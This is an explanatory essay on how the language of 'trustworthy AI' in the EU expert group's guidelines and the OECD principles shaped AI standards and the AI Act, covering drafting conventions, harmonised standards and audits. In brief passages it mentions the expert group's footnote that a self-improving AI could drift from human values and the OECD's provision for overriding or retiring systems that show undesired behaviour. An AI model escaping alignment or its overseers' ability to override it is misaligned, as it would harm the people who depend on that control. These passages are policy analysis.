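# How the vocabulary of trustworthiness shaped what AI standards require

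## What AI standards are and how they bind

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread, testing a helmet or handling complaints. Committees of experts write standards, mostly inside private associations, and companies usually follow them by choice. The main organisations writing standards for artificial intelligence are ISO and IEC, which are international, and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance with a similar role. Since 2018 these bodies, along with the European Union and the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries), have described the AI they want as "trustworthy".

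The word "trustworthiness" appeared in ethics guidelines and moved from there into law and the titles of standards. Its spread is easy to document, but it is harder to establish whether the word changed what developers have to do, because a standard can use a word throughout without attaching any requirement to it.

### From "transparent" to a blank field

In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG), a panel appointed by the European Commission, published guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including transparency. Suppose that some years later an auditor examines a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The auditor asks for the information sheet that customers received with version 4.2 and turns to the part on known limitations, rather than asking whether the software is transparent.

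Five steps connect the guideline to that request:

1. **Principle.** AI should be transparent. A company that ignores the guideline breaks no law.
2. **Legal duty.** The EU's AI Act of 2024 obliges providers of high-risk systems, meaning systems in sensitive uses such as recruitment or in certain regulated products, to give users information about them.
3. **Standard clause.** A committee turns the duty into an instruction, for example: "The provider shall state the known limitations of each version in the accompanying information."
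4. **Evidence.** The company produces something that an outsider can read. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, name user notices, logs and system cards (short public summaries of a system's purpose and limits), with fixed fields and controlled vocabularies so that assessors can compare them.
5. **Audit finding.** The field for limitations on the version 4.2 sheet is blank. The auditor records a nonconformity.

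"Transparency" narrows when a principle becomes a clause in a standard. It could have meant explaining a rejection to the applicant, publishing how the company trained its model, or telling people that software had ranked them. The clause in this example gives the employer a sheet of paper that the applicant never sees. Somebody on a committee made that choice. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis on the EU's approach, concludes that many such value choices fall to standards committees. EU law is meant to guard against this. In Regulation 1025/2012, its general law on standardisation, the European Union (2012) held that lawmakers should define legal requirements precisely so that standards bodies do not misread them, but "transparency" is too vague to fit that rule well.

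### Verbs, and the text that counts

Four ordinary verbs have fixed meanings in a standard. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015) set them out in a short guide for standards committees. "Shall" marks a requirement, which allows no deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility or a capability. The last two confuse newcomers, because "the system may give wrong answers" would, in a standard, permit the system to give wrong answers.

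Auditors check conformity against the clauses that use "shall". If the clause on limitations had used "should", the company could have left the field blank and still claimed conformity.

Drafters also separate normative from informative text. Normative text contains the provisions, including every "shall". Informative text, which includes notes, examples and many annexes, helps readers understand the provisions but adds no requirements. A technical report, one of the document types that ISO and IEC publish, is entirely informative. It may survey many ways of explaining a model's output, but no company can fail an audit against it. The definitions in a vocabulary standard are normative, but they set the meaning of words and don't require any conduct, so they affect an audit only when a "shall" in another standard uses a defined word.

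CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* also limits European drafters to requirements that somebody can verify objectively, and it bans phrases such as "sufficiently strong" as subjective. By the same reasoning, a committee could not write that a system "shall be sufficiently transparent", let alone that it "shall be trustworthy". The vocabulary of trustworthiness can therefore affect what an auditor checks only indirectly, through definitions, the choice of subjects or the choice of what to measure.

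### Four kinds of content

Some normative clauses constrain a developer far more than others. The table separates four kinds of content. The sample wordings are illustrative and all concern robustness, which is roughly a system's ability to keep working when conditions change.

| Kind of content | Illustration | What an auditor can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Robustness: ability of a system to maintain its performance when inputs vary" | Nothing, until a requirement uses the term |
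| Process requirement | "The provider shall assess robustness before each release and keep the results" | The assessment took place and the records exist |
| Test method | "Add noise of the stated strength to the test images, run the model five times, report the mean error rate and its spread" | The provider measured in the prescribed way |
| Performance threshold | "In this test the mean error rate shall not exceed 2%" | The system reached the figure |

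A company with a fragile product can satisfy the first three rows in full by defining robustness correctly, running the test, and recording and filing a terrible result. Only the threshold stops the product. Management standards often contain a halfway case, in which the provider "shall define acceptance criteria" and then meet them. This is a process requirement, even though it produces a number, because the provider picked the number.

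EN 18286, the first standard for the AI Act, consists mainly of process requirements. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives its scope as requirements and guidance for a quality management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews by which an organisation controls its work. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, a European consumer body that took part in the drafting, welcomed the standard for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". The standard fits a little awkwardly with CEN-CENELEC's general drafting rules, which developed around products with measurable properties. In those rules, CEN-CENELEC tells committees to address the properties of products, not the competence or resources of companies, and not to let users of a standard decide the specification for themselves. The standard still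 has a clear legal basis, because the AI Act itself requires a quality management system.

General AI standards contain few thresholds. Bisconti and Galisai think this is unavoidable, because a standard that covers every sector cannot fix an error rate. A miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. They want general standards to supply processes and families of tests, and sector standards to add the numbers. A profile for clinical triage, for example, would set minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the tool detects) for a stated range of disease prevalence. Gornet, less charitably, thinks standards bodies stay at a high level to avoid hard choices about values, but would also have the details set for specific uses.

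Bisconti and Galisai have the stronger argument on thresholds. But their argument does not justify leaving out test methods, because by their own account a general standard can describe how to measure calibration (whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) or behaviour on unfamiliar data. A lack of thresholds in a general standard is therefore weak evidence that its drafters avoided difficult decisions. A lack of test methods is stronger evidence, although immature science could also explain it. AI models can give different outputs on identical inputs, and Bisconti and Galisai concede that it is hard to write a test that independent laboratories can run with similar results.

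### Certificates and accreditation

A standard is not binding on its own. A company can adopt one and declare that it conforms, or a customer can write the standard into a contract, which makes a breach of the standard a breach of the contract. In certification, an independent body examines the company or product against the standard and issues a certificate. In accreditation, another body, usually a national one, confirms that the certifier is competent.

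Certification to a management system standard shows that an organisation runs certain processes. It is not an assessment of the organisation's software, though a buyer may misread it as one. Certification to an international standard also doesn't settle whether an organisation complies with the law. ISO/IEC 42001, the international management system standard for AI, is the obvious candidate for showing compliance with the AI Act, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions didn't match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard.

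### The European route from standard to law

EU product legislation states "essential requirements", the results a product must achieve, and standards describe how to achieve them. A manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment, draws up a declaration and fixes the CE mark to the product, which can then circulate throughout the EU. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) explains that the AI Act applies this system to high-risk AI and, for the first time, uses it to protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety.

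A standard starts with a formal request. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten subjects: risk management, data governance, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Trustworthiness is not one of the ten, but Gornet and Maxwell read it as a theme that runs through all of them.

A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, then drafts the text through national delegations. CEN-CENELEC recommends at least 50 weeks for writing a draft and 18 more for handling comments. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. Before the text goes out for public comment, an independent consultant assesses it against the law, and the working group has to address each point. National standards bodies later vote on the final version.

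Much of the standard's legal effect depends on one annex, a table that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. Danish Standards' *Checklist* labels this annex ZA in CEN documents and ZZ in CENELEC ones, and classes it as informative yet "an integral part" of the standard. The table a provider uses to see which legal duties the standard covers therefore contains no "shall". Drafters may list a legal requirement there only if a clause clearly addresses it, and they must leave out any clause that goes beyond the law.

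After a standard is published, the European Commission reviews it again and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only after this citation do authorities apply the presumption of conformity, which means they presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's revised request applied this to "harmonised standards or parts thereof", so a provider that follows part of a standard gets the presumption for that part alone. The provider must still comply with the law, but an authority that doubts the system must now show that it does not comply.

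Providers can prove compliance without following harmonised standards, but Gornet and Maxwell consider this freedom close to theoretical because the alternative costs more and takes longer. Providers of certain high-risk systems who apply the standards can also skip assessment by a notified body (an outside assessor, usually a private firm, that a national government has designated). The EU's Court of Justice partly recognised that harmonised standards are binding in practice when it held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that they form part of EU law.

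EN 18286 is so far the only AI Act standard to have been published and cited in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates the citation to 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated that same month, lists the rest as still in development. Their lateness was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission has so far requested no standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. It points their providers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

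### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude. A hospital trusts a diagnostic program when its doctors rely on the results without checking each one. Trustworthiness is a property of the program, or of the organisation behind it, that may warrant such reliance. Doctors may distrust a sound program, and a reassuring label can raise their trust in a program without improving it. ISO and IEC use "trustworthiness" to mean the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, which ties it to what somebody can demonstrate. EU institutions use the word more broadly, for AI that is, in Gornet's summary, ethical, legal and technically robust. The European Commission treats trust and trustworthiness together when it promises that harmonised standards will support "trustworthy AI systems" and also "foster trust and market acceptance", although a standard could increase trust without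 making AI systems more trustworthy.

### When a word has shaped a requirement

The vocabulary of trustworthiness has shaped a requirement if the requirement would have been different under another available word, such as "safe", "responsible" or "ethical", or under another legal tradition, such as product-safety law, data protection law or the older standards for quality management. If any of these would have produced the same clause, "trustworthy" did not shape it, even if the word appears often in the surrounding text.

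The information sheet for the recruitment software probably fails this test. Makers of machinery and medical devices had to supply instructions and warnings long before there were guidelines for trustworthy AI, and a law on "safe AI" would very likely have required the same sheet. A clause requiring the company to compare its software's error rates for women and men would be a better candidate. Product-safety law developed around physical harm, and Gornet and Maxwell point out that the EU's 2012 standardisation regulation mentions neither ethical criteria nor fundamental rights. But European anti-discrimination law is older than the HLEG and could have led drafters to the same clause.

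Evidence that the word "trustworthiness" shaped a requirement has to be indirect, because nobody can rerun the drafting with a different word. Drafting records can show where a clause came from. If an earlier standard has the same clause, or a parallel document reached it under another name, the word is less likely to have produced it. A change in what a committee works on does not show that the requirements changed. JTC 21 took up a project on "AI trustworthiness characterisation" although the Commission's request contained no such subject, which suggests that the word influenced the committee's agenda. Gornet warned in 2025 that the resulting framework might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. If it does, the word will have led to a new standard without changing what developers must do.

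## The EU expert group defines trustworthy AI, 2018 to 2020

In June 2018 the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members, and asked it for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment. The group released a draft of the guidelines in December 2018 and the final text in April 2019. In July 2020, the last month of its mandate, it added a checklist for organisations to assess their own systems. The EU first used "trustworthy AI" as a defined term in these documents.

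### The names on offer

By 2018 governments, companies and researchers already had several names for the AI they wanted. "Ethical AI" was among the earliest and most popular. It meant AI in line with moral values, without specifying whose, and some readers took it to mean a machine that behaves ethically. The UN's telecommunications agency promoted "AI for good", meaning AI that helps meet the UN's development goals. "Beneficial AI" came from researchers. It was the theme of a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, and was associated with technical work on AI safety and an interest in the long-term future. "Responsible AI" described the conduct of the people who build and deploy systems more than the systems themselves.

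The Commission's slogan was "ethical, secure and cutting-edge AI" made in Europe. The High-Level Expert Group on AI changed this to "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" in its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018). The group gave a commercial reason for the word as well as a moral one. It argued that people would not adopt a technology they distrust, and that Europe would then lose much of AI's economic and social benefit. It also argued that AI that was "demonstrably worthy of trust" would win users and give Europe "a unique brand of AI". The group's argument suited a Commission strategy whose first pillar was more investment, to boost uptake, and whose third was an ethical and legal framework.

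The argument works only if people come to trust the systems that deserve it, and the draft cites no evidence that they do.

The group also did not compare "trustworthy" with the rival names. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response to the draft on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss researchers, Loi asked what the word adds to "reliable" or "ethical". The best answer is probably that the group's definition requires both qualities. A well-meant diagnostic program that breaks down does not meet it, and neither does a dependable program with a bad purpose. The word therefore suited the group's purpose, but "responsible" could have included both qualities too, since a responsible developer also tests the product.

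### Two components become three

In December 2018 the group defined trustworthy AI as having two components. The first was "ethical purpose", which covered respect for fundamental rights, applicable regulation, and core principles and values. The second was technical robustness and reliability, because a well-meaning developer can still hurt people through poor engineering.

More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft, and Smuha (2019) described how the group responded in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, and so was well informed but had an interest in defending the result. Numerous commenters complained that the draft ran law and ethics together, which was confusing at best and at worst looked like "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to keep binding rules away. The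 group asked a small legal task force to fix this, and "ethical purpose" was split into two components. In the April 2019 text, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust, with robustness now covering a system's social setting as well as its engineering.

After separating law from ethics, the group took compliance with the law for granted and wrote guidance only for the other two components. The guidelines did not tell companies which laws applied to their software. The group's requirements therefore began as voluntary ethics, even on subjects the law already covered, such as privacy under data protection law. Many of them later reappeared as legal duties in the AI Act.

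Commenters also found "made in Europe" too narrow and wanted the framework to apply to any AI used in Europe, wherever its maker was based. Others asked what to do when two principles conflict, for example when a developer needs sensitive personal data to detect bias. The draft had said little about such trade-offs except that there was no set way to deal with them, but the final text has a section on them.

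### Principles and requirements

The guidelines move from abstract to concrete in three layers: ethical principles, requirements for AI systems, and questions for developers.

The group took the draft's five principles from AI4People, a project whose lead author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the group. AI4People had reviewed dozens of existing principles and sorted them under four headings familiar from medical ethics: beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm), autonomy and justice. It then added a fifth, explicability, meaning that people can understand a system and hold somebody accountable for it. The final guidelines drop beneficence and list four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Smuha names beneficence as one of the most controversial points in the group, but does not set out the arguments on either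 side.

The group derived ten requirements from the principles in December and seven in April. The table lists the seven with their sub-items, as Smuha gives them, next to the closest requirements in the December draft.

| Requirement, April 2019 | Sub-items | Closest requirements, December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Governance of AI autonomy; respect for human autonomy |
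| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack and security; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoidance of unfair bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
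| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability and environmental friendliness; social impact; society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimisation and reporting of negative impact; trade-offs; redress | Accountability |

The group reduced its ten requirements to seven, mainly by merging four pairs. It added one new requirement, societal and environmental well-being, which covers some of what the principle of beneficence had included.

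Among the draft's sub-items, traceability means keeping a record of the system's decisions and of the process behind them. The group noted that such a record may show how a decision came about without showing why. A fallback plan covers what happens when something goes wrong. For example, the system might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing. Auditability means that inspectors can check the algorithms, the data and the design process. Reproducibility means that an independent evaluator can get the same results, which the group admitted is difficult with complex systems that are sensitive to how they were trained.

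Little of this list probably depends on the word "trustworthy". The principles came from medical ethics by way of a project that called for a "Good AI Society", and a group writing guidelines for "ethical AI" would very likely have arrived at privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability too. Robustness is more likely to depend on the word, because the group argued directly from it in the draft, writing that "trustworthiness requires" results whose accuracy outsiders can confirm and reproduce. But the group also cited AI researchers' growing concern about reproducibility, and supporters of "beneficial AI" had made safety research central to their term. The word "trustworthy" may have helped to put accuracy and security on the same list as dignity and fairness, but it is much harder to argue that accuracy and security would have been missing from European policy without it.

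### The red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had the task of drawing up "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. He worked with Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando. *No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, reports that Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and arrived at a list that included the scoring of citizens, automated identification by facial recognition, AI systems that pass as human, and research on autonomous weapons. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the document. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, gave a similar account and named as a driving force the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

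The terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" appear in neither the December draft nor the April 2019 guidelines. The group must therefore have dropped them before it published anything, so the public consultation cannot have been the cause. The draft lists the four subjects under the heading "critical concerns" and notes that members had not agreed on how far these subjects raised concerns.

The draft's wording on these subjects is uneven. A passage on rights says that "citizens should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". Five pages later, the draft says only that scoring by public authorities "endangers" freedom and autonomy, especially when it is disproportionate or lacks a legitimate purpose. The group backed the European Parliament's call for a common legal position on autonomous weapons, but also noted that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. It was firmer on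 covert AI, writing that a person always has to know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine.

Metzinger overstated when he said of the final text that "there are no more non-negotiable ethical principles in this document". Smuha quotes two passages of the final guidelines that contradict it. In one, the group held that some rights and principles, such as human dignity, are absolute and not open to balancing. In the other, it wrote that where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, work on a system "should not proceed in that form".

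The group kept a limit in principle, but dropping the red lines was still a real loss because compliance with them could have been checked. A red line prohibits a specific use, so a company or an auditor can tell whether, for example, a system is being built to score citizens for a government. Under a rule against violating human dignity, the company has to judge its own product, and it will tend to judge generously if it has already spent money on it.

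### The passage on longer-term risks

The December draft also has a short passage on three longer-term concerns: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that reach their own moral judgements and act on them), and artificial general intelligence that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group warned that such a self-improving system might lose alignment with human values even if its designers had built those values in carefully. The group placed these developments in the very distant future and thought they might be very unlikely, but it proposed research to reduce the uncertainty because the harm could be very high. It also noted that the passage was "highly controversial" among its members.

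Smuha reports that long-term risk caused more discussion than any other subject, and that members argued about it until the last hour of their last meeting. They widely accepted that long-term risks deserved assessment but disagreed about whether general intelligence and moral agents counted as such risks. The final guidelines mention these scenarios only in a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta, it records that some members saw them as examples of long-term risk and many others found them unrealistic.

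The opposition to the passage seems to have come from outside industry. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. Loi and the other signatories of AlgorithmWatch's response, though unsympathetic to the business members, also objected to the passage. They thought that including hypothetical harms without scientific evidence would make the whole document less credible. This fits Smuha's remark that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide by stakeholder group.

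Häggström, who was not a member of the group, supports part of Metzinger's account. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Häggström recalled helping Metzinger with some text near the end of the process, none of which was kept, and shared Metzinger's disappointment. Häggström can confirm that the text was dropped but is a weaker source on who removed it.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and the case for compromise

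Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with the lobby associations, which is half the group. They also counted four ethics experts and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. Loi counted 24 members from business, 17 academics, five from civil society and six others. Business was the largest bloc on either count, though the categories are debatable. Pachl thought the group was too dominated by industry and pointed out that it had no academic expert on data protection.

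Smuha defends the group by pointing to its rules. Members had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed, so no bloc could simply impose its view. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissent. None did, including Metzinger, although the guidelines state on their first page that members do not necessarily agree with every statement in them. Industry was included because companies would have to apply the guidelines voluntarily and might have ignored a text written without them. The members also had only nine months to cover a subject on which computer scientists and ethicists used even the word "bias" differently. Fundamental rights gave them common ground because European states had already accepted those rights.

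This defence overlooks that consensus, while it stops a bloc from adding what others reject, also lets a determined minority keep things out. A red line needs everyone's agreement, or at least their silence, while a "concern" needs much less. The procedure and the lobbying both favoured "concerns" over red lines, and the available accounts don't show how much each contributed.

In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger called the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" and also the best document in the world on the subject. Metzinger's more serious charge was that companies use ethical debate to delay legislation. The timetable gives this some support, since the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 for fear of missing the deadline for the guidelines. The group's second report, from June 2019, is evidence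 against it. In that report, the same 52 members urged the EU to explore binding rules for the critical concerns and, for systems with a significant impact on people's lives, to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and oversight before use.

### The assessment list

The third layer of the guidelines is a list of questions, sorted by requirement, for the teams that design, build or deploy a system. The group had planned to test the questions on a few uses before publishing the final text. The draft named medical diagnosis and treatment, autonomous driving, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. Smuha writes that the deadline made testing them impossible. Metzinger, in a passage Häggström quotes, counted the case studies among the things that had been "destroyed". Lack of time may explain their loss better than lobbying does.

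Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reported that the Commission planned a pilot phase from June 2019, which ran until 1 December. In July 2020 the group published the revised questions as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, or ALTAI. The European Commission's web page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) presents ALTAI as a self-assessment checklist, available as a document and as a web tool. No outsider has to check an organisation's answers about its own system, and a bad answer has no legal consequence.

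The questions on human oversight illustrate the method. The table paraphrases the six in the December 2018 draft, the forerunner of ALTAI, and gives invented answers for a company that sells software for ranking job applicants.

| Question | A possible answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a process for human control at each stage, if needed? | Yes, a recruiter approves every shortlist | Whether recruiters ever change one |
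| Is there a "stop button"? | Yes, the employer can switch off the ranking | Whether anyone has tested it, and how long it takes |
| In what ways does the system act without human oversight? | It filters out incomplete applications | How many good applicants it loses that way |
| What measures keep decisions under human responsibility? | The contract makes the employer responsible | Whether recruiters have time to exercise it |
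| What measures exist to audit and remedy problems? | An annual review | What the last review found |
| Who verifies that people can and will govern the system properly? | The head of product | Whether that person can delay a release |

The exercise has some value, because a company that cannot name anyone for the last row discovers a gap with little effort. But every answer in the middle column could be true of a company whose recruiters approve each shortlist in two seconds without reading it. To find out whether oversight works, someone would have to plant errors in the rankings and count how many the recruiters catch. The six questions don't require such a test or any minimum result.

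Elsewhere in the draft list, the organisation also chooses how it is assessed. For fairness, accuracy and safety, the questions are which definition it uses and how it measures each one. Under fallback plans, it reports whether it has set thresholds for unacceptable failure, and any threshold is acceptable. These are process requirements without the mandatory "shall". The group warned that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes" and promised that the list would include specific metrics, but the December version has none. The group said it kept the list general because AI used for songs and AI used for cancer treatments need different tests. As with general standards, that may excuse the missing thresholds, but not the lack of any method for testing whether a human overseer notices mistakes.

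### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Some critics thought that the group had gone wrong with its first word. In the same op-ed, Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", on the ground that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson had argued in 2018 that no one should trust AI at all. Spelled out, the objection runs as follows:

1. Trust is more than reliance. Someone who relies on a ladder that breaks is disappointed, but someone whose friend breaks a promise may feel betrayed. The philosopher Annette Baier made the possibility of betrayal the mark of trust.
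2. Only someone who can mean well or ill, and can keep or break a commitment, can betray anybody.
3. AI systems have no intentions or commitments of that kind.
4. An AI system can therefore be reliable or unreliable, but not trustworthy or untrustworthy.
5. Experts who advise governments should describe technology accurately, so they should call machines "reliable" and keep "trustworthy" for people and institutions.

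The last step reflects a practical worry that if people place their trust in the machine, then when something goes wrong they may overlook those who built it, sold it and chose to use it.

Smuha answers this objection by quoting a paragraph that the group added to the final guidelines. In it, the group explained that it meant "trustworthy" to apply to the whole arrangement around a system, including everyone who develops, deploys and uses it. Those people can keep or break commitments, so steps 3 and 4 no longer count against the definition. The reply also fits the seven requirements, because a company can offer redress and consult stakeholders but software cannot.

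If it is the people who deserve trust, the critics are right that "trustworthy AI" is a misleading name, and the explanation is easily lost. In Smuha's summary, the actors and processes involved in AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. On the Commission's web page, the same sentence is about "trustworthy AI" and does not mention the actors.

Another reply is to reject step 1. People say that they trust their car, and researchers who study robots distinguish trust in a machine's performance from trust in a social partner who may be sincere or insincere. A machine can be trustworthy in the first sense. But that sense is very close to "reliable", so it does not answer Loi's question about what "trustworthy" adds. It also cannot support the requirements on democracy, fairness or redress, which go well beyond dependable performance.

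Defenders could also point to the law, which treats companies as persons able to owe duties and breach trust even though they have no minds, and argue that an AI system might have a similar status. This argument fits the guidelines poorly, because the group wanted responsibility to stay with humans and warned in its draft that artificial moral agents could undermine that. Finally, defenders could argue that the public already sees AI as something like a person, so official language should do the same. The evidence for this public view is mixed. People hold robots partly accountable for mistakes, but in experiments they return favours less readily to an AI than to a human stranger.

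Metzinger also argued that an unscrupulous company or government with good, robust AI will be better at behaving badly, a point that does not depend on the meaning of trust. Such AI is not trustworthy by the group's definition, which requires ethics as well as robustness. However, the organisation under suspicion is the one that fills in the checklist used to apply that definition.

Even people who accept the phrase "trustworthy AI" can mean at least five things by it. They may mean that a system works properly and safely, that it deserves the trust of the people who use or encounter it, that these people judge it to be trustworthy, that these people experience it as trustworthy, or that it deserves everyone's trust. Each meaning requires different evidence. Engineers can test whether recruitment software works, and researchers can survey recruiters about their opinion of it, but a good survey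 result is weak evidence that the software works. A rejected applicant may also have reason to distrust software that serves the employer well.

Loi raised a related difficulty about transparency. Trusting someone partly means relying on them without checking, so a framework built on records, audits and explanations seems an odd way to promote trust. The difficulty mostly goes away if different people do the checking and the trusting, as when airline passengers rely on inspectors to check the aircraft. But this requires someone to do the checking, and the group's scheme made outside audits optional.

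Loi's most practical question was about retrained models. Loi asked whether users who had good reason to trust the old version have the same reason to trust the new one, and whether changing even one item of training data makes it a different system. The draft's general answer is that assessment should continue throughout a system's life, but it does not specify how large a change requires the organisation to go through the questions again.

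## The OECD principles and the spread of the term, 2019 to 2024

The OECD worked on its own principles at almost the same time as the EU group. In May 2018, a month before the Commission set up that group, the OECD's committee on digital policy agreed to convene experts on principles to "foster trust in and adoption of AI". More than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and on 22 May ministers adopted it as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

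### Legal status and wording

Governments that adhere to an OECD recommendation make a political commitment that is not legally binding, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry it out. Forty-two countries signed up to the AI recommendation at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019). By December 2023 there were 46, including non-members such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The OECD calls the recommendation the first intergovernmental "standard" on AI, but it is not the kind of standard that ISO or CEN publishes, and no auditor certifies companies against it.

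*Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Hogan and colleagues, 2020) uses ISO's drafting rules to classify the statements in the OECD principles and the EU group's guidelines. It counts 19 normative statements in the OECD principles, all of them recommendations, and 68 in the EU guidelines, 21 of them classed as requirements. Lewis and colleagues took this as a sign that certification or enforcement might follow in the EU. They were right about EU policy, but the evidence was thin. They had counted every "must" and "critical" in a voluntary document, and they suspected that some of the differences in wording came from having many authors.

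The OECD describes its aim as "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI", which combines two of the rival names of 2018. Stewardship is something people do, so the phrase makes people responsible for the systems in their care. This partly answers Metzinger's objection that only humans can be trustworthy, though the adjective still describes the machine. The Recommendation defines five terms, including "AI system" and "AI actors" (those who play an active part in a system's life, including its operators), but not "trustworthy AI", so readers have to work out its meaning from the principles. The preamble gives the same commercial motive as the EU group, that trustworthiness helps AI to spread, and the OECD hoped to make trustworthiness "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

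### Five principles and seven requirements

The first of the five 2019 principles is that AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality. The second covers human-centred values and fairness, the third transparency and explainability, and the fourth robustness, security and safety. The fifth is that the people and organisations behind AI systems should be accountable for them. A second part of the Recommendation contains advice for governments on matters such as research funding and retraining workers. The table compares the EU group's seven requirements with the OECD's original text.

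| EU group, April 2019 | Closest OECD text, May 2019 | Missing from the OECD principles |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human rights; "capacity for human determination" as an example of a safeguard | Human oversight by name |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Accuracy; reproducibility; fallback plans |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy and data protection, within a list of values | Quality and integrity of data; access to data |
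| Transparency | Transparency and explainability; traceability, placed under robustness | Nothing substantial |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Equality, diversity and fairness; inclusion of underrepresented groups | Accessible design; stakeholder participation |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; democratic values | Nothing substantial |
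| Accountability | One sentence making AI actors accountable; information for challenging an outcome, placed under transparency | Auditability; reporting of negative impacts; trade-offs |

Most of the gaps in the OECD principles concern things a developer would have to measure or open to inspection. For example, the principles ask that systems "function appropriately" rather than that they be accurate, and do not suggest how to tell whether they do.

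The EU group's requirements also have gaps. Their headings and sub-items do not mention labour rights, economic inequality or systematic risk management at each phase of a system's life. Risk management matters most for later law, because the AI Act made it a duty and it was one of the ten subjects on which the Commission requested standards. On this point the OECD's list was closer to the Act than the EU group's was. This does not show that the OECD influenced the Act, because risk management was an established discipline with its own ISO standard long before 2019.

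Lewis and colleagues compared both lists with ISO's guidance on social responsibility and found that neither covers fair competition, although a few large companies dominate AI development. They also thought the coverage of labour issues was weak, given the concern about automation.

### Robustness, security and safety in two versions

In 2019 this principle had three paragraphs. Under the first, systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle, so that under "normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions" they pose no unreasonable safety risk. Under the second, AI actors should ensure traceability, and under the third, they should manage risk systematically.

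The first paragraph of the OECD's Principle 1.4 reads like product-safety law, which has long made manufacturers think about foreseeable misuse. The same wording could have appeared in a recommendation on "safe AI". The OECD's explanatory page, *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, notes that consumer protection laws already identify unreasonable safety risks, and leaves governments to decide how far those laws apply to AI.

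When ministers revised the Recommendation in May 2024, they moved traceability and risk management to the accountability principle and put two new paragraphs in their place. The first recommends mechanisms to protect the integrity of information, a response to AI-generated falsehoods. The second recommends mechanisms, "as appropriate", for overriding, repairing or retiring AI systems "safely as needed" if they might do undue harm or show "undesired behaviour".

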